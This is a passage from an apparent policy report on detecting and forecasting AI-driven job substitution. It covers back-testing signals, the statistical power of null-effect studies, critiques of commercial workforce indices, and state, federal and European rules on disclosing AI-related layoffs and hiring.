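Many signals of AI use tend to occur together. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that across sectors, the share of US firms using AI correlated at 0.92 with the share using cloud computing and at 0.90 with the share using specialised software. When the study tried to separate the three technologies' links with employment, the estimate for AI changed sign and was not statistically significant. Schubert found that industries that mentioned generative AI more in earnings calls also mentioned it more in job postings. These correlations may be weaker across individual companies, because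 averaging over a sector removes much of the noise.

The signals also share causes. A well-funded software company is more likely than a typical firm to pay for AI, recruit AI specialists and discuss both with investors. Treating these as three independent pieces of evidence would mostly count the company's funding and industry three times.

With enough past cases, a statistical model can estimate how much each signal adds to the others. With too few, a forecaster could use only the best signal from each group of similar ones, such as one purchase and one change in hiring. Two remarks by the same chief executive are more likely to mislead for the same reason than a renewed AI contract and a drop in job postings for support staff.

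### How to test the forecasts

In a back-test, a forecaster applies a method to past data and compares its predictions with what happened. It is easy to make a method look good this way, because its designer already knows the outcomes. A fair test needs several safeguards:

- Use only information that was available on the forecast date. Revelio Labs' estimates change as people update their online profiles, so a test on today's data would use details that nobody had at the time.
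- Choose the signals and thresholds on one set of firms and test them on others, preferably in a later year. Firms in the same year share the same economy, so testing on new firms alone could reward a method that had merely learned about one slump.
- Compare the results with a forecast from past hiring alone. A shrinking team often keeps shrinking, so a complicated index may owe its success to that.
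- Publish new forecasts, with dates and probabilities, before the outcomes occur, and later report all of them.

Borri and colleagues followed part of this advice by measuring exposure just before the Claude Code release. They also noted that Anthropic had built one of the occupational scores partly from Claude usage two months after the release, so they used that score only as a retrospective benchmark.

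Forecasters can grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for firms that substituted and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. In the invented example, giving every firm a 20% chance scores 0.160. Updating on the stronger signal lowers the score to 0.140, while updating on the public statement lowers it only to 0.1597. In a real test, an updated forecast would need to score lower than the forecast from past hiring.

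A test also needs enough firms. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 20%, a researcher would need about 20 substituting firms and 20 others. To detect the difference between 50% and 45%, the researcher would need about 1,560 of each. A small test could therefore easily miss a weak signal.

### What a finding of "no effect" rules out

That 80% is the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Low power also makes it hard to interpret studies that find no significant fall in employment. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked how large a fall such studies could have missed.

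Meng and Chen started from surveys in which US workers reported using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and saving time equal to 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. Each hour of AI use therefore saved about 0.36 hours. If employers had turned all of this saved time into lower employment, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, employment would have fallen by roughly 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent using AI.

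They then used data from a large US household survey to re-estimate two earlier comparisons of more and less exposed occupations. Neither showed a significant fall in employment, but the first was compatible with a response of up to 0.39 and the second with one of up to 0.45. So neither could rule out that employers had cut jobs to match every hour saved, though the first came close to ruling it out.

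In the first comparison, full conversion would have reduced employment in the exposed occupations by about 4.6% relative to the rest. The data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of nearly 8%. With that much uncertainty, the comparison would have detected a 4.6% fall only about 30% of the time. These figures are approximate and were calculated from the published results.

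The bounds depend on several assumptions, in particular that people in more exposed occupations use AI for proportionally more of their time. Meng and Chen also made many of their choices after seeing the results. One variant of the first comparison seemed to rule out full conversion until they increased the number of random resamples from 499 to almost two million.

Their work shows that surveys of this size are too imprecise to settle whether AI has displaced workers, since the same data are also compatible with job gains. In another comparison, of 686 occupations, they calculate that the standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% to rule out full conversion, which would take four to eight times as much independent data. Heavier AI use would also help, because the same rate of conversion would then produce a larger fall, which is easier to detect.

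### Commercial indices

Some companies already sell combined signals. Clarecast, which sells workforce forecasts to insurers and investors, published a report in 2026 on what it calls "Quiet Restructuring". According to HCL Review's *Clarecast Releases 'The Quiet Restructuring' Report*, a company fits the pattern if it meets four conditions:

- It uses at least 20 technologies.
- Its workforce has been flat or shrinking for 12 months.
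- Clarecast forecasts that its headcount will fall by at least 5% over the next year.
- A vice-president or more senior executive has left in the past 30 to 60 days.

More than 1,300 US companies met all four conditions. None of them requires evidence that a company uses AI. Clarecast counts technologies from job postings, so a large company that runs many ordinary databases and payroll programs could easily reach 20. A forecast based on past hiring already reflects a shrinking workforce. The third condition is itself a forecast, so the index cannot be independent evidence that the forecast is right.

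Clarecast claims at least 80% accuracy for its headcount forecasts, but its announcement does not define accuracy or describe a test. If the forecast were only whether a company's headcount will shrink by 5%, and one in five companies did shrink that much, a model that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. Clarecast's chief executive told Search Engine Journal, in *4 Warning Signs Your Marketing Team Is Next For AI Cuts*, that it had back-tested its models on more than ten years of data. The report cautions that "every number is a model output".

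Clarecast also says the signals appear 12 to 18 months before a public announcement. The article fits the pattern to Meta's May 2026 layoffs after the fact, and partly with other evidence, such as an internal memo and spending on AI infrastructure. Almost any large layoff would have some warning signs in hindsight. A fair test would also count the companies that had the same signs but did not cut jobs.

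Clarecast found that human resources, operations and finance teams had been smaller than expected for about 17 months at companies that later announced AI-driven restructuring, whereas the same teams were slightly larger than expected at companies that restructured for other reasons. This finding is worth testing properly on new companies. If it holds, it would be a useful early sign of AI-driven restructuring in specific functions.

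Clarecast also found that companies with AI-driven restructurings were nearly 1.7 times as likely to have already appointed someone such as a chief AI officer as companies that restructured for other reasons. If 20% of all restructurings were AI-driven, the share would be about 30% among companies that had already made such an appointment. But the comparison covers only companies that restructured, so it cannot show how likely a company with a chief AI officer is to restructure.

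Larridin's scores have had a more demanding test, though students carried it out with the company. Companies at the top of Larridin's overall AI maturity index had revenue growth 9.5 percentage points higher than those at the bottom. After adjustments for sector, size and earlier growth, the gap shrank to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. A composite score can therefore appear to predict performance when it mostly reflects which companies are large and already growing.

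### When companies know which signals people watch

A signal may become less reliable once investors, journalists or regulators act on it. A company that fears bad publicity could leave old job advertisements online, while one that wants to look efficient could remove them and recruit through agencies. A company could also buy AI through a general cloud contract, so that payment records no longer show the AI purchase. Li found that chief executives with more to gain from a higher share price talked more about AI, which suggests that companies respond to such incentives, at least when doing so takes little effort. How far they would distort purchases or job postings is unknown.

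In the invented example, suppose half of the substituting firms that used to show the stronger signal learn to hide it. The signal now appears at 30% of substituting firms, and the chance that a firm showing it is substituting falls from 43% to 27%. A forecaster who kept using the old figure would be overconfident that firms showing the signal were substituting, and would miss more of the substituting firms that didn't show it. Signals that are expensive to fake should hold up better, but forecasters can confirm this only if they keep measuring the signals' error rates after people start using them.

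### When AI itself changes

AI has improved so quickly that relationships from a few years ago may no longer hold. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance projects are not whole jobs, and a successful test does not mean companies have adopted the agent. But an improvement this large might greatly change how agents affect hiring.

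The way people use AI has changed too. Agents accounted for 8.5% of the text that models processed through OpenRouter in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global use, and its customers may be unusual, but the change is too large to ignore. Raymond and Dillon warn that any single study, including their own, covers only one generation of products.

Better AI could make a purchase either a stronger or a weaker signal. Suppose substitution becomes twice as common, raising the prior from 20% to 40%, and 80% of substituting firms now show the stronger signal. If 20% of other firms still show it, a firm with the signal has a 73% chance of substituting, and the old estimate of 43% would be much too low. But if nearly every firm buys AI, a purchase will no longer distinguish substituting firms from the others. With a 20% prior, a purchase made by 95% of substituting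 firms and 90% of the others would raise the chance only to 21%. Forecasters would then have to look at how much a company spends, for which function, and what staffing its contract is based on.

Estimates based on five years of data may describe tools that companies have stopped buying. Forecasters can reduce this problem by recording which tools each estimate comes from and giving more weight to recent data. However, a single year contains fewer firms and outcomes than five, so a method that relies on the past year's data is less precise and may detect only large effects.

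## Which disclosure rules could expose the gap

Companies keep private much of the best evidence about their staffing plans, including their AI bills, their contract terms and the number of people they hire for each kind of job. Governments could require them to report some of it. So far, the US states that have acted have mostly asked employers whether AI caused a mass layoff and relied on their answers.

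### New York's checkbox

In March 2025, New York became the first state to add a question on automation to the WARN form, which employers there must submit at least 90 days before a mass layoff. An employer ticks a box if the cuts are due to "technological innovation or automation", then states on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) described the change as minimal but symbolically significant.

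New York's form covers smaller layoffs than the federal rule does. The federal rule applies to employers with at least 100 staff that lay off at least 50 people at one site. New York's rule applies to employers with at least 50 staff and can cover a layoff of 25, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley (HR Grapevine, *WARN filings*, 2026), all of which had talked about adopting AI tools. The published counts cover only about the first year, so an employer may have ticked the box since.

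One explanation is that AI caused few layoffs. Raymond and Dillon found no measurable rise in departures at firms that got Copilot sooner, and executives in the four-country survey expected AI to reduce jobs mainly through hiring. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years, but he said October's cuts were about company culture and not driven by AI, at least for now. If so, Amazon was right to leave the box blank.

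The other explanation is that employers don't admit when AI is behind layoffs. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells layoff-management software, as saying there was "real reputational risk" in blaming AI. The first company to tick the box on New York's WARN notice could expect headlines and would gain nothing. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the state had not made clear what counts as automation or whether employers must answer.

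National figures give this explanation some support. Employers publicly attributed nearly 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025. New York has about 6% of US jobs, so an even spread would have put around 3,300 of those cuts in the state. The cuts were probably not spread evenly, because a few technology companies based elsewhere can dominate the national total. Still, it would be surprising if none had affected New York.

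The absence of ticks is better evidence about how often employers admit to automation than about how often it happens. If each company had a 2% chance of ticking the box, the chance of seeing no ticks from 160 companies would be only 4% (0.98¹⁶⁰), so the true rate of ticking was probably below 2%. But if AI contributed to one layoff in ten and only one in 20 of the employers responsible would say so, the chance of seeing no ticks would be about 45%.

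### Connecticut and California

Two more states have since passed laws on the same subject. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law on 27 May 2026, according to FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers* (2026). California's governor signed Senate Bill 951 (SB 951) on 30 September. The table compares both laws with New York's form, using the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) and the final text of California's law in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

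| | New York | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | March 2025 | October 2026 | July 2027, according to Giella |
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days, under the federal rule | 60 days |
| Smallest mass layoff covered | 25 people | 50 people, under the federal rule | 50 people within 30 days, at a site with at least 75 staff |
| Required link to technology | Layoffs due to innovation or automation | Layoffs related to AI or another technological change | Layoffs caused wholly or substantially by AI or other automation |
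| Further detail | Which technology | Up to the Labor Commissioner | Number, occupation and location of the jobs, the tasks automated and the type of AI |
| Penalty for a missing answer | Unclear | None in the section that creates the duty | Up to $500 a day for failing to give the required notice |

California's starting date is uncertain. The text of SB 951 does not mention July 2027, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

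Both laws define AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. They also cover technology other than AI, so a "yes" in Connecticut could refer to a chatbot or a new warehouse conveyor, unless the state's form separates the two.

The two states also set different tests for AI's role in layoffs. Connecticut's test is whether the layoffs are related to AI, while California's SB 951 requires AI to be a "substantial" cause but does not define the word. If a bank closes a call centre because customers are leaving and a chatbot can handle the remaining calls, the layoffs are clearly related to AI, but it is debatable whether AI was a substantial cause. The bank could answer yes in Connecticut and file an ordinary notice in California for identical layoffs, so adding or comparing the two states' totals would be misleading.

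California's extra details are useful because outsiders can check some of them. If an employer reports that AI will take over invoice processing and then advertises for invoice clerks three months later, the claim looks doubtful. The state must publish a summary of these notices and a quarterly statewide total, which should make AI washing easier to detect. But the notice must carry the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top, which may make employers more reluctant to name AI.

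The penalty does little to overcome that reluctance. At $500 a day, a 60-day violation would cost an employer at most $30,000, or $600 per worker in a layoff of 50, though an employer that gives no notice can also owe back pay. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that SB 951 did not change the thresholds, notice period or penalties. The bill also gives the state no procedure for checking the cause an employer reports.

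Other parts of the Connecticut law, and a second California law signed on the same day, regulate AI that helps managers decide whom to hire, discipline or dismiss. Those rules do not show whether AI has taken over anyone's work.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

All three states collect the employer's explanation during a mass layoff, but the evidence points mainly to reduced hiring. If AI let an insurer with 400 claims clerks manage without replacing the 2% who leave each month, it would have 314 clerks a year later. It would have lost more than a fifth of these jobs without having to file a notice in any of the three states.

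Most of the jobs lost to AI might not be counted in layoff notices. As a rough calculation, suppose AI reduces the number of jobs by 100, and two thirds of the reduction comes from hiring fewer people, as executives in the four-country survey expected. About 33 jobs are then lost in other ways. If half of those are lost in layoffs large enough to require a notice, and one employer in five admits that AI was the cause, the state's total would be about three. The last two proportions are invented, but even if every employer were honest, the total would be no more than 33.

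Policymakers lack reliable data on AI's role in layoffs, hiring freezes and abolished positions, according to analysts for a California State Assembly committee. California came close to addressing this. Earlier drafts of SB 951, which CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, would have required employers to file a notice whenever they stopped hiring for a job because of AI, with a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to file. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, employers would have had to state which tasks were involved, who developed, sold or leased the AI, why they were using it, and whether they had created other jobs as a result. Forecasters could have used these notices to link a particular purchase to a particular hiring freeze.

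Lawmakers removed this notice before the final vote. An earlier amendment had already widened the test for layoffs. The 22 June version required employers to report only layoffs of at least 50 people caused entirely by AI or other automation (Thomson Reuters (2026)), whereas the final law also covers layoffs that AI substantially caused.

The hiring notice would have had its own weaknesses. The law still defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as the permanent end of hiring for an occupation or position. An employer that cut its intake of clerks from 100 a year to five would not meet this definition, and one that stopped hiring them entirely could call the freeze temporary.

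The definition remains because California's employment department must report to the legislature on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The report may recommend a public notice for hiring freezes but doesn't have to. By 1 January 2027, researchers at the University of Connecticut must recommend ways to track job losses from AI and further data for the state to collect. They must also assess AI's possible impact on entry-level jobs.

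### Bills that would count unfilled positions

A bill in Congress would go further than the state laws. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report four numbers each quarter:

- People laid off substantially because AI had replaced or automated their work.
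- People hired substantially because of AI.
- Positions occupied in the previous quarter that the employer had decided not to refill, substantially because of AI.
- People it was retraining because of AI.

Employers would have 30 days after the end of the quarter to report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results within another 30 days and analyse the net effect twice a year. The Labor Department would decide which large private companies to include.

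The third number would count the clerks' jobs that the insurer does not refill, but not jobs that a company decides not to create. Suppose a bank lays off ten people because of AI, hires five AI specialists, leaves 30 positions unfilled and cancels plans for 20 new ones. Its report would show a net loss of 35 jobs, although the bank has 55 fewer than it would have had without AI. The report could also overstate the loss. If AI lowered the bank's costs and it won enough new customers to need 40 more branch staff, it might not report those hires as being due to AI.

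The bill has no penalty for failing to report or for reporting falsely. It would require the government to publish the data behind its reports, and it provides confidential procedures only for unlisted companies. If the published data identified listed companies, they would have the same reason to deny AI's role as New York employers do. The bill would let the government collect the numbers through an existing survey, which could reduce this problem if the survey's confidentiality rules applied.

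In June 2026, members of both parties introduced a House version with the same reporting requirements, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Most of the other recent bills in Congress on AI and job loss would help workers rather than collect data from employers. Many would fund training, and one from Senator Ron Wyden would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

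New York's legislature has passed a bill that goes further than the Clarity Act. Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reported that both houses approved the AI Labor Information Act in June. It would apply to listed companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees that operate in the state. Each year, they would have to report how many workers AI had displaced, how many jobs it had created, how it had changed working hours, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. They would also have to explain their business reasons for using AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

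That explanation could be revealing if a company said it aimed to reduce labour costs. But the state would publish only an analysis by sector, region and business size, so the public could not compare a company's answer with what it tells its staff. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the act by early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that legislators were urging her to decide.

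### What securities law requires

Under a rule that the SEC adopted in 2020, listed companies must state how many people they employ and describe any staffing measures they focus on in managing the business, where this information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They do not have to report hires, departures or occupations. In 2023 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended adding staff turnover, total labour costs and the number of full-time, part-time and contingent workers, but the SEC has not required them.

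A new accounting standard will help a little. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, listed US companies must show how much of each main expense, such as the cost of sales, is employee pay. If pay within the cost of sales falls from $80 million to $70 million while sales grow, the company is producing more for each dollar of wages. Investors will still not know whether it hired fewer people, moved jobs to a cheaper country or outsourced them. Most of the first annual figures will appear in early 2028.

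Securities law also prohibits false statements to investors, and regulators have used it against AI washing. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people were still intervening in the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with deceiving investors. They alleged that he had claimed AI was completing purchases that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere were making by hand.

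Both cases concern a company that allegedly overstated its automation. They should make executives more careful about such claims, particularly when former staff can testify about who did the work. A company that plays down automation is harder to pursue. A statement that AI has not replaced any employee may be literally true if the company has merely stopped hiring, and investors may not have lost money by believing it. US law also protects many statements about the future if companies attach suitable warnings. Most remarks about AI productivity on earnings calls concern future gains, so executives can still be vaguely optimistic.

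### European consultation before adoption

European workers' representatives often learn about a technology before the company introduces it. A 2002 EU directive requires many employers to inform and consult them about threats to employment and about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Countries may apply it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20.

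Since 2021, Germany's works council law has explicitly required employers to tell the council when they plan to use AI in work processes, and has allowed the council to call in an expert to assess it. French employers with at least 50 staff must consult an elected committee before introducing new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until its consultation was complete. The company had described their use as a pilot, but the court treated it as the start of a rollout because employees were already using the tools.

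Consultation happens at roughly the pilot or contract stage, much earlier than a layoff notice. Representatives can also ask follow-up questions, which a checkbox does not allow. If managers promise a works council that no jobs will be cut and promise investors lower labour costs, the council can confront them with both statements. This recreates some of the mutual discipline that Farrell and Gibbons described.

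Outside forecasters benefit less, because employee representatives may have to keep business information secret and many workplaces have no representatives. An employer may also present AI as a tool for existing staff, then decide a year later not to replace those who leave. If the staffing forecasts from consultations were published after a delay, outsiders could compare them with later hiring, but employers might then write vaguer forecasts.

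### Reporting conduct instead of causes

Governments could ask employers for facts they already record instead of relying on their explanations. The invented figures below are for the insurer's claims department, which is assumed to handle the same number of claims each year. In both versions of 2027, the department employs 78 fewer clerks without having laid anyone off, so a rule requiring layoff notices would reveal nothing.

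| | 2026 | 2027, if AI does the work | 2027, if a contractor does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks at the start | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Hires | 96 | 12 | 12 |
| Separations | 96 | 90 | 90 |
| Clerks at the end | 400 | 322 | 322 |
| Spending on contractors | $1 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| AI spending band | Under $100,000 | $1 million to $5 million | Under $100,000 |

The hiring figures show that demand for clerks fell, and the spending figures suggest why. The insurer can report both without saying that AI replaced anyone. The next table lists five designs, including one that would keep such reports confidential.

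| What companies would report | What it would reveal | Main cost | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires and separations by function | Falls in hiring that headcount hides | Sorting job titles into standard occupations | Rename jobs, or hire through another subsidiary |
| Contractor spending by type of work | Work moving off the payroll, or freelancers losing it | Sorting invoices | Bundle labour into a larger service contract |
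| AI spending in bands | When a company adopts AI, and on what scale | Separating AI from other software | Buy AI as part of a cloud or office subscription |
| Staffing assumptions in business cases | Whether managers approved AI in order to save posts | Low where a written case already exists | Describe the saving as freed time, or give no number |
| Any of these, confidentially to a statistical agency | Patterns across companies, but not the conduct of a named one | Secure systems and staff at the agency | Report carelessly, because outsiders cannot check |

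A report of hires and separations by function would be the most useful for forecasting employment. It would also be fairly hard to falsify, because hires minus separations must equal the change in headcount, and auditors could compare the figures with payroll tax records.

The United States already has much of the system needed to collect hiring data by occupation. Every quarter, employers report each worker's pay to state unemployment insurance offices, and the Census Bureau uses these records to publish hires and separations by industry, place and age. Most states do not collect workers' occupations, so the data cannot show whether insurers have stopped hiring clerks. Alaska already asks employers for this information, and other states could do the same.

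Contractor spending would be most useful alongside the hiring figures, because it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

AI spending bands would need adjusting for company size, because $2 million a year is $100,000 per person at a company with 20 staff but $20 per person at one with 100,000. Companies should also give separate figures for the computing power used in products they sell and the computing power used for their own staff's AI. Vendors could make the rules harder to evade by listing the price of AI separately when they bundle it with other software.

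Business cases would be easiest to use in the public sector, where officials often have to write them already. A government could require each business case for software to state how many posts the department expects to need with and without it, then publish the actual number a year after installation. Repeated comparisons would show how reliable these forecasts are. Officials would have some incentive to omit staff savings, but doing so would make the purchase harder to justify.

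Confidential filing gives companies less reason to mislead, because an honest answer cannot make the news. The agency could still help expose a gap between what companies say and what they do. For example, it could let approved researchers examine the filings of companies that had publicly denied replacing workers and publish the group's average change in hiring. This would test the denials without naming any company, but it would be less useful to an investor or employee who wanted to know about one employer.

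### Employers' objections

Employers object first to the cost of disclosure. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). California's employment department also estimated that an earlier, broader version of the bill would cost it $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026)). Using existing payroll records and exempting small firms would reduce the burden of reporting hires. Reporting contractor and AI spending would take more work because companies would have to sort invoices, so it might be better to collect that data from a sample of companies.

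Confidentiality is a stronger objection to some disclosure rules than to others. Hiring figures could show competitors that a company was abandoning a product, and precise AI spending could reveal the discount it had negotiated. Reporting spending in broad bands would mostly hide the discount. Publishing hires a year late would protect business plans, but technical hiring in the Copilot study began to fall about five months after a contract review, so the figures would arrive too late to warn anyone. Private business cases are more sensitive because they may contain wage offers and plans that managers have not approved, which is a good argument for requiring only public bodies to disclose theirs.

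Employers can also fairly object that they often do not know whether AI caused a change in staffing. A manager who hires three people instead of five may have considered sales, interest rates and a new chatbot together. This is a serious problem for the Clarity Act and the New York bill, which both require employers to separate the causes. It is a much weaker objection to reporting hires and spending, because researchers can investigate the cause by comparing many companies. Readers might still mistake every fall in hiring for automation, so governments should publish changes in sales or output alongside the figures.

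Companies might delay adopting useful AI if it could put them on a list of firms that replace workers. Requiring every company above a certain size to report its hires, whether or not it uses AI, would largely remove this incentive. Publishing each company's AI spending band would leave the incentive in place, and some companies might hide their spending or buy less AI. New York's form can't show how large this effect would be, because no company risked the publicity in the form's first year.

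A government could require companies to report hires, separations and AI spending confidentially each quarter, which would give official statisticians early warning. It could also require listed companies to publish their hires and separations by broad function once a year, in the report that already gives their headcount. Outsiders would then see a hiring freeze even if the company never announced one.
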